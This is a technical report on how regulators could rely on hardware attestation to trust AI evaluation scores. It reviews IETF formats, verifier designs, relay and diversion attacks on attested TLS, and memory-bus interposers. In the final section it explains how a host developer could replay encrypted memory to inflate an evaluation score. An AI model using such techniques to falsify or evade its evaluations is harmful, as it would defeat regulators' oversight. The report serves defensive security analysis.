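same initial state + same inputs ⇒ same states and same outputs, whatever the host does

This is close to what an AI evaluation needs, since it would mean that a hostile host can't change the score. But the model covers AMD's specification, and Fabricked succeeded because the firmware omitted a check. In the model, the attacker also can't directly modify a protected VM's state, which all three ETH attacks did. Weerasena and colleagues leave out the security processor's initialisation on the grounds that a trusted cloud provider carries it out correctly, but in Fabricked the host attacks that stage.

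## Common formats and shared verifiers, 2019–2026

A regulator that accepts evaluation scores from all these platforms has to read every vendor's evidence or trust someone else to read it. In 2019 the IETF set up a remote attestation working group to make this easier with common formats. By December 2026 the group had finished its formats for claims and for packaging evidence, but its format for a verifier's conclusions was still a draft.

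### What each format carries

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed list of claims about a device or its software. Each claim has a name and a value, such as the hardware model, the firmware version or the verifier's nonce. A token can be readable text (JSON) or a compact binary encoding (CBOR), and can hold separate sets of claims for different parts of a machine. Arm uses EAT for its evidence, but the main server processors do not. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that Intel's TDX quotes and AMD's SEV-SNP reports are still binary structures that each company defines for itself. Even an EAT may contain proprietary claims, which a program can read but not interpret without the vendor's rules.

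The conceptual message wrapper (CMW) accommodates this variety by labeling a piece of data so that the receiving program can identify its type, while leaving the data unchanged. One wrapper can hold a TDX quote together with the Intel certificates needed to check it.

CoRIM is a format for the endorsements and reference values that a verifier needs from other organisations. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, expect several suppliers to describe one machine, each covering the components it knows best. For an AI evaluation, AMD could supply the values for its firmware and an auditor the measurement of the test image. CoRIM can also express a minimum version, so any verifier could apply a published AMD requirement of "at least 28" for the SNP firmware on an EPYC 9004, the number that indicates the Fabricked fix. Each vendor's products still need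 their own profile of the format. Fossati (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements*, defines one for Arm.

Two more drafts cover the verifier's conclusions. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a small set of conclusions and a number for each. *EAT Attestation Results* (EAR; Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines the signed token that carries them.

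| Format | Carries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EAT | Claims about a device or its software | RFC 9711, April 2025 |
| CMW | Any attestation message, with a label for its type | RFC 9999, July 2026 |
| CoRIM | Endorsements and reference values | Draft of 1 November 2026, in the working group's last call for comments |
| AR4SI | The meaning of a verifier's conclusions | Draft of May 2026, due to expire on 19 November |
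| EAR | A verifier's signed result | Draft of May 2026, due to expire on 27 November, waiting for another document that it refers to |

The last two are some way from completion, and the security considerations section in each is still a placeholder. Fossati and colleagues list three software libraries for EAR, all from Project Veraison, and describe one as alpha quality and the other two as pre-alpha.

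### One AMD report and one Intel quote

Suppose the developer runs the same test image on an AMD server and an Intel server, and sends both pieces of evidence to one verifier. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues divide the verifier's work into five steps:

| Step | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Shared between vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpack the request | Wrapper with a report | Wrapper with a quote | Code |
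| 2. Read the evidence | AMD's binary layout | Intel's binary layout | Nothing |
| 3. Check the endorsements | AMD's certificate chain | Intel's certificate chain, revocation lists and TCB info | Nothing |
| 4. Apply the policy | Launch measurement, firmware versions | MRTD, runtime registers, patch level | Code, but not reference values |
| 5. Sign the result | EAR | EAR | Code and format |

Steps 2 and 3 contain most of the difficult code, and no IETF format eliminates either step. In TrustMee's tests, certificates and other supporting files added about 22 kilobytes to a request for Intel and about 2 for AMD. In step 4, one program can compare claims with reference values for both machines, but each machine needs its own rules because the Intel launch measurement usually leaves out the kernel.

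The verifier then fills in what Voit and colleagues call a trustworthiness vector. It has up to eight entries, which cover the machine's identity, its configuration, the programs it loaded, its files, its hardware, the secrecy of its memory, the secrecy of its storage, and the sources of its data. Each entry is a whole number from −128 to 127. Standard values from 2 to 31 are "affirming", those from 32 to 95 are warnings, and those from 96 to 127 are "contraindicated", meaning the verifier rates the machine untrustworthy in that respect. A zero or a missing entry means the verifier has reached no conclusion. Most negative numbers are for reasons that the standard does not define.

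For the two test machines, a verifier could reasonably produce this:

| Entry | AMD | Intel | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardware | 2 | 2 | Genuine and supported |
| executables | 3 | 2 | 3: only approved programs loaded during boot; 2: only approved programs, scripts and files loaded during boot or later |
| runtime-opaque | 2 | 2 | Memory encrypted and hidden from the host's software |
| Overall status | affirming | affirming | |

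The Intel machine gets the stronger value for executables if its software extends a runtime register with everything it loads after boot. SEV-SNP has no such register. The working group has discussed splitting this entry into one for boot and one for run time, and *AR4SI and EAR*, a slide deck from one of its IETF meetings, lists the split as a current topic. Under the current draft, only someone who reads the individual numbers can see the difference, because the overall status, which must be no better than the worst entry, is the same for both machines here.

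### What the common result leaves out

The vector does not contain the measurement, the chip ID, the patch level or the 64 bytes of data that the test code put into the evidence. EAR has optional fields for claims copied from the evidence, the name of the verifier's policy, and the complete original evidence. In an AI evaluation, the most serious omission would be the 64 bytes, since they tie the score to the run. Without them, the result would show that genuine hardware had loaded the approved test code, but not whether the score was 71 or 91. The regulator should therefore require the optional fields. The complete evidence also allows a second verifier to repeat the whole check later.

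EAR also has two optional places for a nonce, and a relying party can easily read the wrong one. The verifier copies the first from the request, which shows that the result is recent. It extracts the second from the evidence, which shows that the evidence is recent. A relying party that compared the second nonce with its own could have caught the replayed evidence that Veraison accepted in Sokolov's tests.

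Even an "affirming" result can mean that the verifier didn't check the important software. In an example from Fossati and colleagues, an Arm CCA machine has one result for the platform and another for the VM. The verifier may not have reference values for the VM's software, so it omits the executables entry. The VM's status is still "affirming", because the verifier recognised its identity and found nothing wrong. Fossati and colleagues leave it to the relying party to complete the appraisal, which in an AI evaluation would mean checking the test software itself.

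Two verifiers can also disagree about the same evidence while both following the draft. If a TDX server lacks the fixes from February 2026, a verifier using Intel's default TCB info could assign 2 for hardware, while one using Intel's early version would assign 32, for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities. Voit and colleagues expect a verifier to publish the kinds of check it performs, but don't require it to show how it chose a particular number. The working group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, places formats for verifiers' policies out of scope. A regulator that wants comparable results therefore has to specify the policy itself.

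Common formats let one program process results from every vendor's machines, but they don't make the vendors' guarantees equal. Before AMD fixed Fabricked, a malicious host could obtain a signed report with a false measurement, and a verifier would have given it the same affirming numbers as an accurate report. The entry for memory secrecy covers access by the operating system, the hypervisor and other programs, but not by someone with a device on the memory bus.

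Voit and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that different types of enclave "need not be treated as equivalent", and recommend that a relying party require evidence of which type it is dealing with. They have not settled how to compare identities across types, and they list as an open issue which document, if any, should try to match Intel's hash of a developer's signing key with the nearest equivalent on Arm.

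### Three designs for a shared verifier

Most shared verifiers, including Veraison and the open-source Confidential Containers project's Trustee, have a plugin for each platform. The number of platforms grows faster than the number of chip vendors. Trustee treats TDX and SEV-SNP as four platforms because Azure's confidential VMs wrap each one's evidence in virtual TPM data. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues counted 11 plugins in Trustee.

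These plugins read data that an attacker may have written, often using large libraries written in C or C++, where a parsing error can let the attacker take over the program. Trustee runs its plugins inside the verifier's own process, so a fault in the code for one obscure chip could compromise the results for every vendor. Veraison runs them as separate processes, which gives some protection. Both projects also maintain their own code for SEV-SNP and CCA. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues regard this as duplicated effort, but it would let a regulator send the same evidence to both verifiers in an important evaluation and investigate any disagreement.

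Alternatively, the regulator can have a company check the evidence. Intel Trust Authority does this online and returns a signed token, and Microsoft Azure Attestation offers a similar service. The regulator then needs very little vendor-specific code but must trust another party, because anyone who controls the service's signing key can approve an evaluation that never took place. Using Intel's service for TDX evidence adds less risk, since Intel already controls the root key. Microsoft's service is a more awkward choice when the evaluation runs on Azure, because Microsoft then operates both the server and the verifier, and it also develops its own AI models.

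Intel's Faithful Verification lets customers check its verifier service. A customer submits a token and receives SGX quotes showing that every part of the service that produced it ran unmodified code in an enclave. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, states in its documentation, *Remote Attestation*, that this protects customers even if the service's operator is malicious. The check makes tampering by the operator harder, but it isn't independent evidence, because TDX quotes and the proof of the verifier both depend on SGX attestation keys. A weakness that exposed those keys could undermine both.

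TrustMee, a prototype from researchers at Aalto University, Ericsson and Ghent University, removes vendor-specific code from the verifier. The evidence comes with either a small program that can check it or the name of that program. The program is in WebAssembly, a portable format originally designed for web browsers, and the verifier runs it in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Ahmad (2024) tried the idea earlier in *Multi-Platform Attestation Verification* by loading modules for SEV-SNP reports into Veraison.

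TrustMee lets the party being checked supply the program that checks its evidence, so a developer could send one that approves everything. To prevent this, TrustMee hashes the program and puts the hash in the signed result, along with the public key of whoever signed the program. The verifier's policy must list the hashes or signers it accepts for each platform. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could label its evidence as a TDX quote and have it judged under the TDX rules. A policy that lists only signers is easier to maintain, but it may admit an old program with a known flaw until the signature expires or the signer revokes it, so for an evaluation, the regulator should list exact hashes.

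The prototype checks evidence from SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX. Its designers say it could also support Arm CCA, but they haven't built that part. They did build programs to check two kinds of software evidence. One reads the policy that limits which requests a confidential VM running containers (packaged applications) will accept from an untrusted host. It confirms that the hardware evidence covers the policy, then lists the permitted containers and commands, whereas Trustee reports only the policy's hash. A regulator could use this list to check whether the host could have run an extra command during a test. The other program checks a record of the path execution took through an application, but the prototype doesn't yet tie that record to hardware evidence.

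Sadri Sinaki and colleagues compared TrustMee's speed with Trustee's, with 50 runs for each setting and the checking programs already loaded:

| Platform | Time relative to Trustee's own plugin | Time relative to a plugin using the same library |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | 3.67 times as long | Not separately tested |
| SEV-SNP, with cryptography outside the sandbox | 1.47 times as long | Not separately tested |
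| TDX | 3.3% faster | 3.17 times as long |
| SGX | 6.7% faster | 2.7 times as long |

TrustMee was faster than Trustee on the Intel platforms only because its designers replaced Intel's library with a faster one written in Rust. The sandbox made checking about three times slower. This slowdown hardly matters for an AI evaluation, because even the 1.47-fold slowdown for SEV-SNP added less than 3 milliseconds. Preparing a program for first use took about half a second for SEV-SNP and a quarter of a second for TDX.

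If the sandbox holds, a faulty checking program can affect only the results for its own platform. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues report two past flaws in the compiler they use, from 2021 and 2023, that could have let a program escape. They also assume that an approved program interprets its platform's evidence correctly, and that the hardware can't sign false measurements or patch levels. Fabricked and BreakFAST broke the second assumption, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign false evidence without the hardware. Veraison and the commercial services depend on the hardware in the same way, because careful parsing can't expose a false statement with a valid signature.

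### One product with two verification paths

Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. Some deployments use AMD processors and others use Intel. A proxy on the customer's side verifies the deployment before sending it any data, and chooses the right procedure automatically:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the processor's evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
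| Who checks the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's online service, then the proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who chooses the nonce | The proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| What the deployment sends the proxy | Raw evidence | A token valid for a few minutes |
| Processor measurements | Launch measurement and a virtual TPM's PCRs | MRTD and four runtime registers |
| Who signs the result | The proxy, with a key that exists only while it runs | Intel |

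In both cases, the confidential VM generates its own encryption key pair and binds the public key to the evidence, and Cohere publishes the expected measurements in the same signed releases. Customers see the same kind of verification badge in the app. But an AMD customer relies on AMD for the processor and on NVIDIA for the GPU and the verdict on it, while an Intel customer relies on Intel for the processor and for the verdict on the whole machine. The AMD customer's evidence is also generated in response to their own nonce, whereas the Intel customer's token may be a few minutes old.

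A regulator who ran the proxy could check the AMD evidence without asking Intel or Cohere for a verdict, although NVIDIA would still have to judge the GPU. The resulting record carries only the proxy's temporary signature, so it would be hard to use as proof for anyone else unless the regulator also published the raw evidence. With Intel, other people could check the token's signature against Intel's published keys, but they would have to accept Intel's verdict. Neither path is clearly better, and a customer can't tell from a single badge which one was used.

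### The case for a shared vocabulary

Voit and colleagues argue that without common results, every relying party would have to learn the formats and meanings of many vendors' products, which they call unreasonable. O'Donoghue makes a broader case in *Scaling Remote Attestation*, written for GlobalPlatform, an industry body that develops standards for secure hardware. He reports on a workshop where standards bodies, companies and academics discussed how to make attestation work across industries. He blames slow adoption on incompatible approaches in different industries, and describes growing support for the IETF's architecture as a common foundation. Modern machines also combine components from several vendors, so a single machine may need more than one verifier. He considers coordinating all these organisations as much of a problem as the technology.

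This case is persuasive as long as nobody treats the shared vocabulary as a guarantee. The difference between a 3 and a 2 for executables is informative only because both machines use the same scale. A common format also lets a regulator write most of its requirements once and add the AMD or Intel conditions separately. The working group sensibly left policies out of scope, because a bank and an AI regulator have different needs and a standard policy would suit one of them badly.

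However, individual vendors will still need separate support for years. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that NVIDIA's GPUs use yet another protocol for their evidence, and that cloud companies keep adding their own layers around the processor's. They also discuss an earlier proposal for a universal evidence format, which would have simplified the verifier but required every attester to maintain current reference values for all its components. O'Donoghue expects existing mechanisms to coexist with the standard ones for some time, because the existing ones are deeply embedded and standards take a long time to write.

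## Binding evidence to a connection, 2018–2026

Common formats make evidence easier to read, but a regulator also needs to know that the machine described in the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. IBM researchers showed in 2006 that valid evidence and a valid TLS certificate can describe two different machines, because the certificate identifies a domain name and the evidence identifies software. Engineers kept designing protocols that allowed this mismatch.

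*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker obtains the certificate's private key, redirects a client to the attacker's own computer and forwards evidence from the genuine enclave. The attacker then reads each request, passes it to the enclave over a second connection and returns the enclave's answer, so the client notices nothing wrong.

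Despite this attack, a verifier could still check an AI evaluation's final score against the hash in the evidence, whatever route the evidence took. But the attack would expose secrets sent over the connection. If a regulator sends unpublished test questions meant for an enclave, a developer that controls the other end of the connection can read them and train its model on them.

### Before, during or after the handshake

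A TLS connection begins with a handshake. In the current version, TLS 1.3, it usually runs as follows:

1. The client sends a message called ClientHello, with a random number and a public value g^x.
2. The server replies with ServerHello, which has its own random number and g^y. Both sides can now compute the shared secret g^xy, which an eavesdropper can't.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the conversation so far, and a Finished message confirming that it has the right keys.
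4. The client sends its own Finished message, and both sides use new keys for the application's data.

An enclave can sign its evidence before, during or after this exchange. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, compare the three approaches:

| Evidence signed | What has to change besides the application | Attacks found by March 2026 |
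|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate authorities or other trusted parties | Replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS itself | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None known |

Intel's RA-TLS, from 2018, was an early design of the first kind. The enclave generates a TLS key pair and gets a quote that covers the public key. RA-TLS puts the attestation data in an extension field of an ordinary X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, *PRA-TLS*, 2026). The enclave can sign this certificate itself. The client checks the quote during a normal handshake, so neither side needs a modified version of TLS. Other enclave toolkits, including Gramine and Open Enclave, use similar designs. But the enclave gets the quote before the client connects, so the quote can't contain the client's nonce and may be old.

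Signing during the handshake solves that problem, because the client can send a nonce in its opening message. But TLS had no field for an attestation nonce, so developers reused existing fields. Sardar and colleagues found that Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in confidential VMs, put the nonce in the field meant for the server's hostname. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems for running containers in confidential VMs, had done the same but later moved the nonce to a field meant for protocol names.

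### Diversion to the wrong server

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, tested RA-TLS and an IETF draft that put attestation inside the handshake. They used separate security goals, so that they could see which ones each protocol met:

- An attacker can't alter the evidence about the server's configuration.
- The evidence covers the short-lived key that the server uses to sign the handshake.
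- The evidence is fresh.
- The client has reached the server it intended to reach.

The last goal is what TLS normally provides, and the other three come from attestation. Both protocols sent evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client received information about the server's software but could no longer verify which server it had reached.

Starting from an existing formal model of TLS 1.3, the researchers modelled the protocols in ProVerif, which Sardar had also used on Arm's and Intel's attestation. They found diversion attacks on both protocols. In a diversion attack, the client wants to reach machine A but the attacker connects it to machine B, which can produce acceptable evidence of its own. The evidence correctly describes B and covers a key that B holds, so the client has no reason to reject the connection. In a talk on the research, Sardar reports that the IETF and the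 attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, acknowledged the attacks.

This is dangerous even if B appears to run exactly the same software in a genuine enclave, because B could be a machine whose memory the attacker can read, or a simulator using a stolen attestation key. One compromised machine anywhere would then endanger every client that accepts any genuine chip.

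Sending an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence makes diversion harder, because the attacker also needs the private key for the right domain name. This offers little protection to a regulator checking a developer, because the developer can install its own certificate on any machine. The regulator would also have to specify which chips it accepts.

### Seven bindings that did not stop relay

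In a relay attack, the evidence describes a different machine from the one the client has reached, whereas in a diversion attack it describes the machine the client reached. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet started with a model in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, and asked whether relay was still possible when the enclave signed its evidence during the handshake. An IETF area director had asked for an exhaustive analysis of this approach.

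They tried seven values that an enclave could put in its evidence to tie it to a connection. For each one, they asked whether the evidence was tied to three increasingly useful secrets:

| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret | g^x and g^y |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | Shared secret, ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | The client's application key | Shared secret and every message up to the server's Finished |

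A binding that reaches level 3 also reaches the two below it, as Sardar (2026), in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*, notes. Only level 3 covers the key that encrypts what the client sends to the application. None of the seven reached it, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an Internet-Draft that they have revised many times:

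| Value in the evidence | Where used | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | WhatsApp's private processing, originally | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No known product | None |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the ClientHello | No known product | 1 |
| Server's public key | No known product | None |
| Nonce and early exporter | No known product | 1 |
| Nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, the Consortium's reference implementation, WhatsApp's revised specification | None |
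| Nonce, server's public key and early exporter | March 2024 version of the IETF draft | 1 |

If the evidence includes a nonce but not the server's public key, an attacker can easily relay it by forwarding the client's nonce to a genuine enclave and sending back what the enclave signs. Adding the public key makes the attack much harder, because the attacker has to sign the handshake with the matching private key. In the researchers' attack on this binding, the private key has leaked from the enclave or someone else had it from the start. The title of the vulnerability record for Cocos AI refers to relay "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys".

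Network access alone is therefore not enough to impersonate these products. The assumption of a leaked key is still reasonable, because some operators create the key outside the enclave and load it at run time, and a software bug can expose a key created inside. The key may also be guessable. Sardar and colleagues point to a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. They know of no attested TLS product that failed this way, but the evidence wouldn't have revealed such a failure, because the hardware signs whatever public key the software supplies without checking how it was made. In an AI evaluation, the regulator should at least require the test code to generate its own TLS key, since a developer that supplies the key also has a copy.

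Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence lacked a shared secret. Suppose the client and the attacker share a secret S1, and the attacker and the genuine enclave share another, S2. If the enclave puts a hash of its connection's secret in the evidence, the client receives H(S2) but expects H(S1), and rejects the connection. The attacker can't make the secrets match, because the client and the enclave each contribute fresh random values. But the enclave must compute the hash from its own connection, because if it will sign a hash that someone else supplies, the attacker can send it H(S1).

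The researchers' own proposal for attestation during the handshake reached level 2 but not level 3. Level 3 is difficult because the application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence. To cover that key, the evidence would have to contain a value calculated from the evidence itself. The researchers conclude that level 3 may be impossible during the handshake without further assumptions. Attestation after the handshake avoids this problem because the key already exists.

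### CVE-2026-33697 and the products it affected

The first vendor to hear of the relay attacks was Ultraviolet, which makes Cocos AI. Other projects took longer to respond:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to Ultraviolet |
| 11 January 2026 | They inform the IETF |
| 27 February 2026 | Ultraviolet announces the flaw publicly |
| 26 March 2026 | CVE-2026-33697 appears, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10 |
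| 17–22 July 2026 | The Consortium's project declares its reference implementation vulnerable and archives it |
| 23 July 2026 | The authors of the original IETF draft withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast, severity 7.4 |
| 16–24 August 2026 | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories, both 9.1, and Edgeless another, between 9.0 and 10.0 |
| 3–6 September 2026 | Privasys, which maintains modified TLS libraries, publishes seven advisories and moves attestation to after the handshake |

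The reference implementation was already neglected. In March, Sardar and colleagues noted that nobody had updated it for three years.

In September 2026, Contrast and Meta's service were still listed as vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), a vulnerability notice from later that month, implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix. Privasys had more to fix in October, when OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) reported a critical flaw in how its RA-TLS client checked the origin of data.

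WhatsApp's service had undergone the most scrutiny. The random value that Meta added after Trail of Bits' review prevents replay, but an attacker can forward it to a genuine enclave like any other nonce. Sardar and colleagues say that Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks despite an extensive review, and note that the firm did not use formal methods. Code review can show whether code implements the intended protocol, but here the protocol itself was flawed. ProVerif checks the protocol, so it would miss an ordinary programming error in WhatsApp's client.

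The researchers also conclude from severity scores that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing, but the comparison is weak. The flaw they found in Cocos AI scored 7.5, while Fabricked, which let a malicious host obtain false AMD reports, scored 5.9. However, Ultraviolet's own advisory gave the Cocos AI flaw 7.8, and some physical attacks have no score because vendors exclude them from their guarantees. The researchers also list 14 published records, but three of them are for the Cocos AI flaw. The dates and withdrawals are better evidence that the problem was serious, since several competing projects gave up designs they had been promoting.

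### Did the hardware fail?

News reports described the problem more broadly, and SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) suggested that it affected the foundations of the technology. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objected that the researchers had broken one way of building a protocol, and that the enclaves still isolated their memory and produced genuine evidence. He is right about this finding, although other researchers broke AMD's isolation in separate attacks the same year.

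Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, and recommends the company's approach. A service checks each enclave's evidence and gives a secret to those that pass. The enclaves use this secret to set up their connections, so a machine without it can't take part. According to Van Lare, an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret because it could not attest.

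That doesn't follow, because a genuine chip in an attacker's possession can run the approved software and pass attestation, which is what makes diversion possible. The service also has to deliver the secret to the enclave it checked, so Anjuna's approach still needs a safe binding between the evidence and an encryption key for that delivery. The approach may still be an improvement, because one carefully designed service can make this check for many connections and limit which machines receive the secret.

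### The case for keeping attestation in the handshake

Supporters of attestation during the handshake, which they call early attestation, have revised their design. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) argue that TLS software is the best place for these checks because many people use and examine it, whereas application code tends to be less secure. The application wouldn't need rewriting, and it would send data only after the server had passed. They also recommend pairing the evidence with an ordinary certificate, which addresses diversion.

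Their August 2026 draft replaces the earlier bindings with a new value. In simplified form,

b = H( H(ClientHello, ServerHello), server's public key )

The two opening messages contain fresh random numbers and public values from both sides, so b differs for every connection and neither side can choose it alone. Sheffer and colleagues argue that b gives the same protection against relay as a value computed after the handshake. Everything in b is public, but they say it doesn't need to be secret because an eavesdropper doesn't know the private values behind g^x and g^y.

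Sardar and colleagues reply that b still contains no shared secret. They report that the design fails to reach level 3 both in ProVerif and in a pen-and-paper proof, and that some members of the IETF working group reproduced the failure.

Much of the disagreement is about assumptions. Sheffer and colleagues assume that the enclave generates its TLS key and never releases it, while their critics ask what protection remains if the key leaks. If the key has leaked, an attacker can answer the client with their own ServerHello and calculate the b that the client expects, but they still need an enclave to sign it. An enclave that runs the TLS software itself and signs only values from its own handshakes will have sent a different ServerHello, so it will produce a different b. On this reasoning, the new binding is much stronger than a nonce and a public key, but it is still disputed whether it stops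 every relay attack.

The draft also allows the TLS software to run outside the enclave, with only the private key inside. The host can then choose a value and ask the enclave to sign it, and the enclave can check only that the value matches its own public key. A hostile host would hardly need that signature, since it could read the connection's keys from the TLS software. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their binding doesn't protect TLS software outside the enclave. Running the TLS software there is unsuitable for an AI evaluation in which the developer is the host.

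### After the handshake

The rival design uses exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature that lets either side prove an identity over an open connection. After the handshake, both ends can derive a value from the connection's secrets, and the enclave includes that value in its evidence. The client can ask for evidence again later, which would be useful in an evaluation that runs for days. Early attestation relies on the handshake's own messages. TLS lets a server use those messages after the handshake to ask the client to authenticate again, but a client cannot use them to ask the server, so each later check of a server would need an additional mechanism or a new connection. Sardar and colleagues therefore regard the early check as unnecessary complexity.

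Signing afterwards creates a different risk, because the connection is already usable when attestation begins and a carelessly written application may send its secrets before attestation finishes. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters, speaking as an individual, asked how a formal analysis would show that an application waits for the result. If a regulator's program sent the test questions before checking the evidence, even a perfect binding would come too late to protect them.

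The security case for this design is also incomplete. Sardar, the leading critic of the alternative, is one of its developers. He and his colleagues believe it reaches level 3 and know of no attacks on it, but in 2026 they were still working on the formal analysis.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group has to choose between these designs. Its charter, as the IETF announced it, allows new TLS extensions but no changes to existing messages or to how TLS derives its keys. The group must also work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. The IETF's *SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) Working Group Agenda* for March 2026 included both designs and a third, FACTS, which combines attestation during and after the handshake. Tirumaleswar Reddy, an author of the early-attestation draft, presented the rival design with Sardar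 at that meeting.

At the same meeting, Sardar and Reddy, whose slides name them as Usama and Tiru (2026), asked the group to consider adopting the design that attests after the handshake. In early September, all three proposals were still named as individual submissions, which anyone can make, so the group had apparently not adopted any of them. Sardar's warnings and Sheffer's revised binding are the work of interested authors. Neither is an IETF standard, so a regulator writing requirements now would have to choose a design itself.

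### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, makes a client wait for attestation without changes to existing applications, TLS libraries or certificates. It lets the TLS handshake proceed normally, then holds back the client's outgoing data until it has verified the server. The data then travels over the original connection with no extra layer of encryption.

TLSLatch attests that the server's g^y for the current connection came from inside the confidential VM. If the private value y exists only inside the VM, an attacker who forwards g^y can't compute g^xy and so can't read the connection. This seems to conflict with the argument that evidence must include a shared secret, because g^y is public. The protocol by Stumpf and colleagues used a similar idea with a TPM in 2006. Both protocols depend on the measured software attesting only to public values that it created.

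The designers identify two combinations that are enough for an attacker to impersonate a service and read its clients' requests:

stolen certificate key + usable access to an accepted enclave ⇒ relay

stolen certificate key + copy of the secret that the evidence covers ⇒ relay

In designs that attest the certificate key, the secret covered by the evidence is that same key, so an attacker who steals it satisfies the whole second line. With TLSLatch, the attacker would also need y, which is new for each connection.

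Gu and colleagues built the server on confidential VMs from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon and tested clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. For one-kilobyte requests, TLSLatch took 57% to 66% less time than TNG, an open-source gateway set up to wrap one TLS connection inside another. For 64-megabyte requests, it took 44% to 82% less time than Alibaba's confidential AI service, which encrypts the data separately inside TLS. The time saved matters more to a busy commercial service than to a regulator making one connection.

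TLSLatch does not block the first combination. A developer that hosts its own evaluation already has the certificate key and an accepted machine, so the regulator's questions stay secret only if the developer cannot read that machine's protected memory.

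## Attacks on the memory bus, 2024–2026

A developer that owns a server can try to read its protected memory with a memory interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory modules and reads or alters the traffic. This once seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built their own for under $1,000 in 2025. Another team's interposer for an older type of memory cost under $50 that year, and in September 2026 researchers presented a $159 device that alters data in the type current servers use.

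These attacks work because Intel and AMD both chose to give up protections that Intel's first version of SGX had offered on PCs, so that they could encrypt a whole server's memory with little overhead.

### Cheap encryption for large memories

A processor with memory encryption encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. On PCs, Intel's SGX encrypted every write differently, even when the data and the address stayed the same. It also kept counters that let the processor recognise outdated data. These counters account for most of the overhead. Each 64-byte line of memory needs a counter that changes with every write, and a terabyte contains about 17 billion lines. The chip can't hold that many counters, so SGX kept them in memory under a tree of hashes, and one read could require several more to check the tree. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved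 away from this design on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Server chips use a simpler rule:

C = E(K, A, P)

Here P is a 16-byte block of data, A is its address, K is a key that stays inside the processor, and C is the ciphertext sent to memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2025) calls this a codebook and acknowledges that an observer can compile a dictionary for each block. AMD's encryption is also deterministic.

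Suppose the test code in an AI evaluation keeps the number of wrong answers in one block of memory and writes the block after marking each question. After question 40 it writes 12, and after question 41 it writes 13. An attacker using an interposer sees two different ciphertexts and can't decrypt either, but can tell from the change that the model got question 41 wrong. If the model had got it right, the test code would have written 12 again, producing the same ciphertext.

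An interposer that can alter traffic does more damage. After the second write, it restores the first ciphertext. The processor decrypts the block without any error and gets 12, so the mistake on question 41 is no longer counted. If the attacker repeats this after every later mistake, the error count stays at 12, and a true score of 71 becomes 88. The genuine test code then hashes the false score, and genuine hardware signs it.

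A counter in constant use would usually stay in the processor's cache, so the attacker must also control the host's software to force the counter out to memory. A developer running its own server has that control.

Intel offers an optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, that stores a short authentication code with each line of memory. In simplified form,

T = MAC(K′, A, C)

where K′ is a second secret key. If someone changes C, or moves it to another address, T no longer matches. But nothing in the formula changes over time. An attacker who saves the old C together with the old T can put both back, and the check succeeds. The codes also take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, which gives an operator a reason to leave the mode off.

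Intel's paper states what each mode provides against someone with physical access:

| Protection | Default mode (logical integrity) | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Against replay | No | No |

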